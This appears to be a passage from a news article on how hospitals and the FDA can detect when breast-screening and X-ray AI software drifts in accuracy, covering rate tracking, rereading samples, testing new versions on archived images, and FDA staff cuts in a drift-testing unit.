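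A hospital can detect some changes by tracking the share of examinations that the software clears, flags or rejects, without rereading any of them. If software usually clears 20% of films, chance will rarely move that figure by more than 2.5 percentage points in a batch of 1,000, so a jump to 25% would stand out at once. Confirming that the miss rate had doubled, by contrast, could take thousands of rereads. According to MedTech Dive, breast screening clinics can use ATMON to watch for such changes without adopting Vara's autonomous mode.

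These rates can't show whether the software has become less accurate. It might clear more films because the patients are healthier, or because a new detector makes faint shadows harder to see. It could also start missing one kind of tumour without visibly changing the overall rate. A sudden shift is therefore a reason to reread a sample of films, but rereading is still needed when the rate is steady.

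Planned changes are easier to check. Before installing a new software version, the hospital can run it on a fixed set of old images with known diagnoses and look at every case where the result differs. Old images can't test a new camera, so the hospital would need to photograph some patients with both cameras or return to full human reading for a few weeks, similar to ChestLink's staged start at a new site.

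The FDA has fewer people to look for such problems. Current and former employees told Reuters that in early 2025 the agency lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a unit that tested whether an algorithm's performance deteriorated over time. The US health department said it was still recruiting specialists in digital health and AI.
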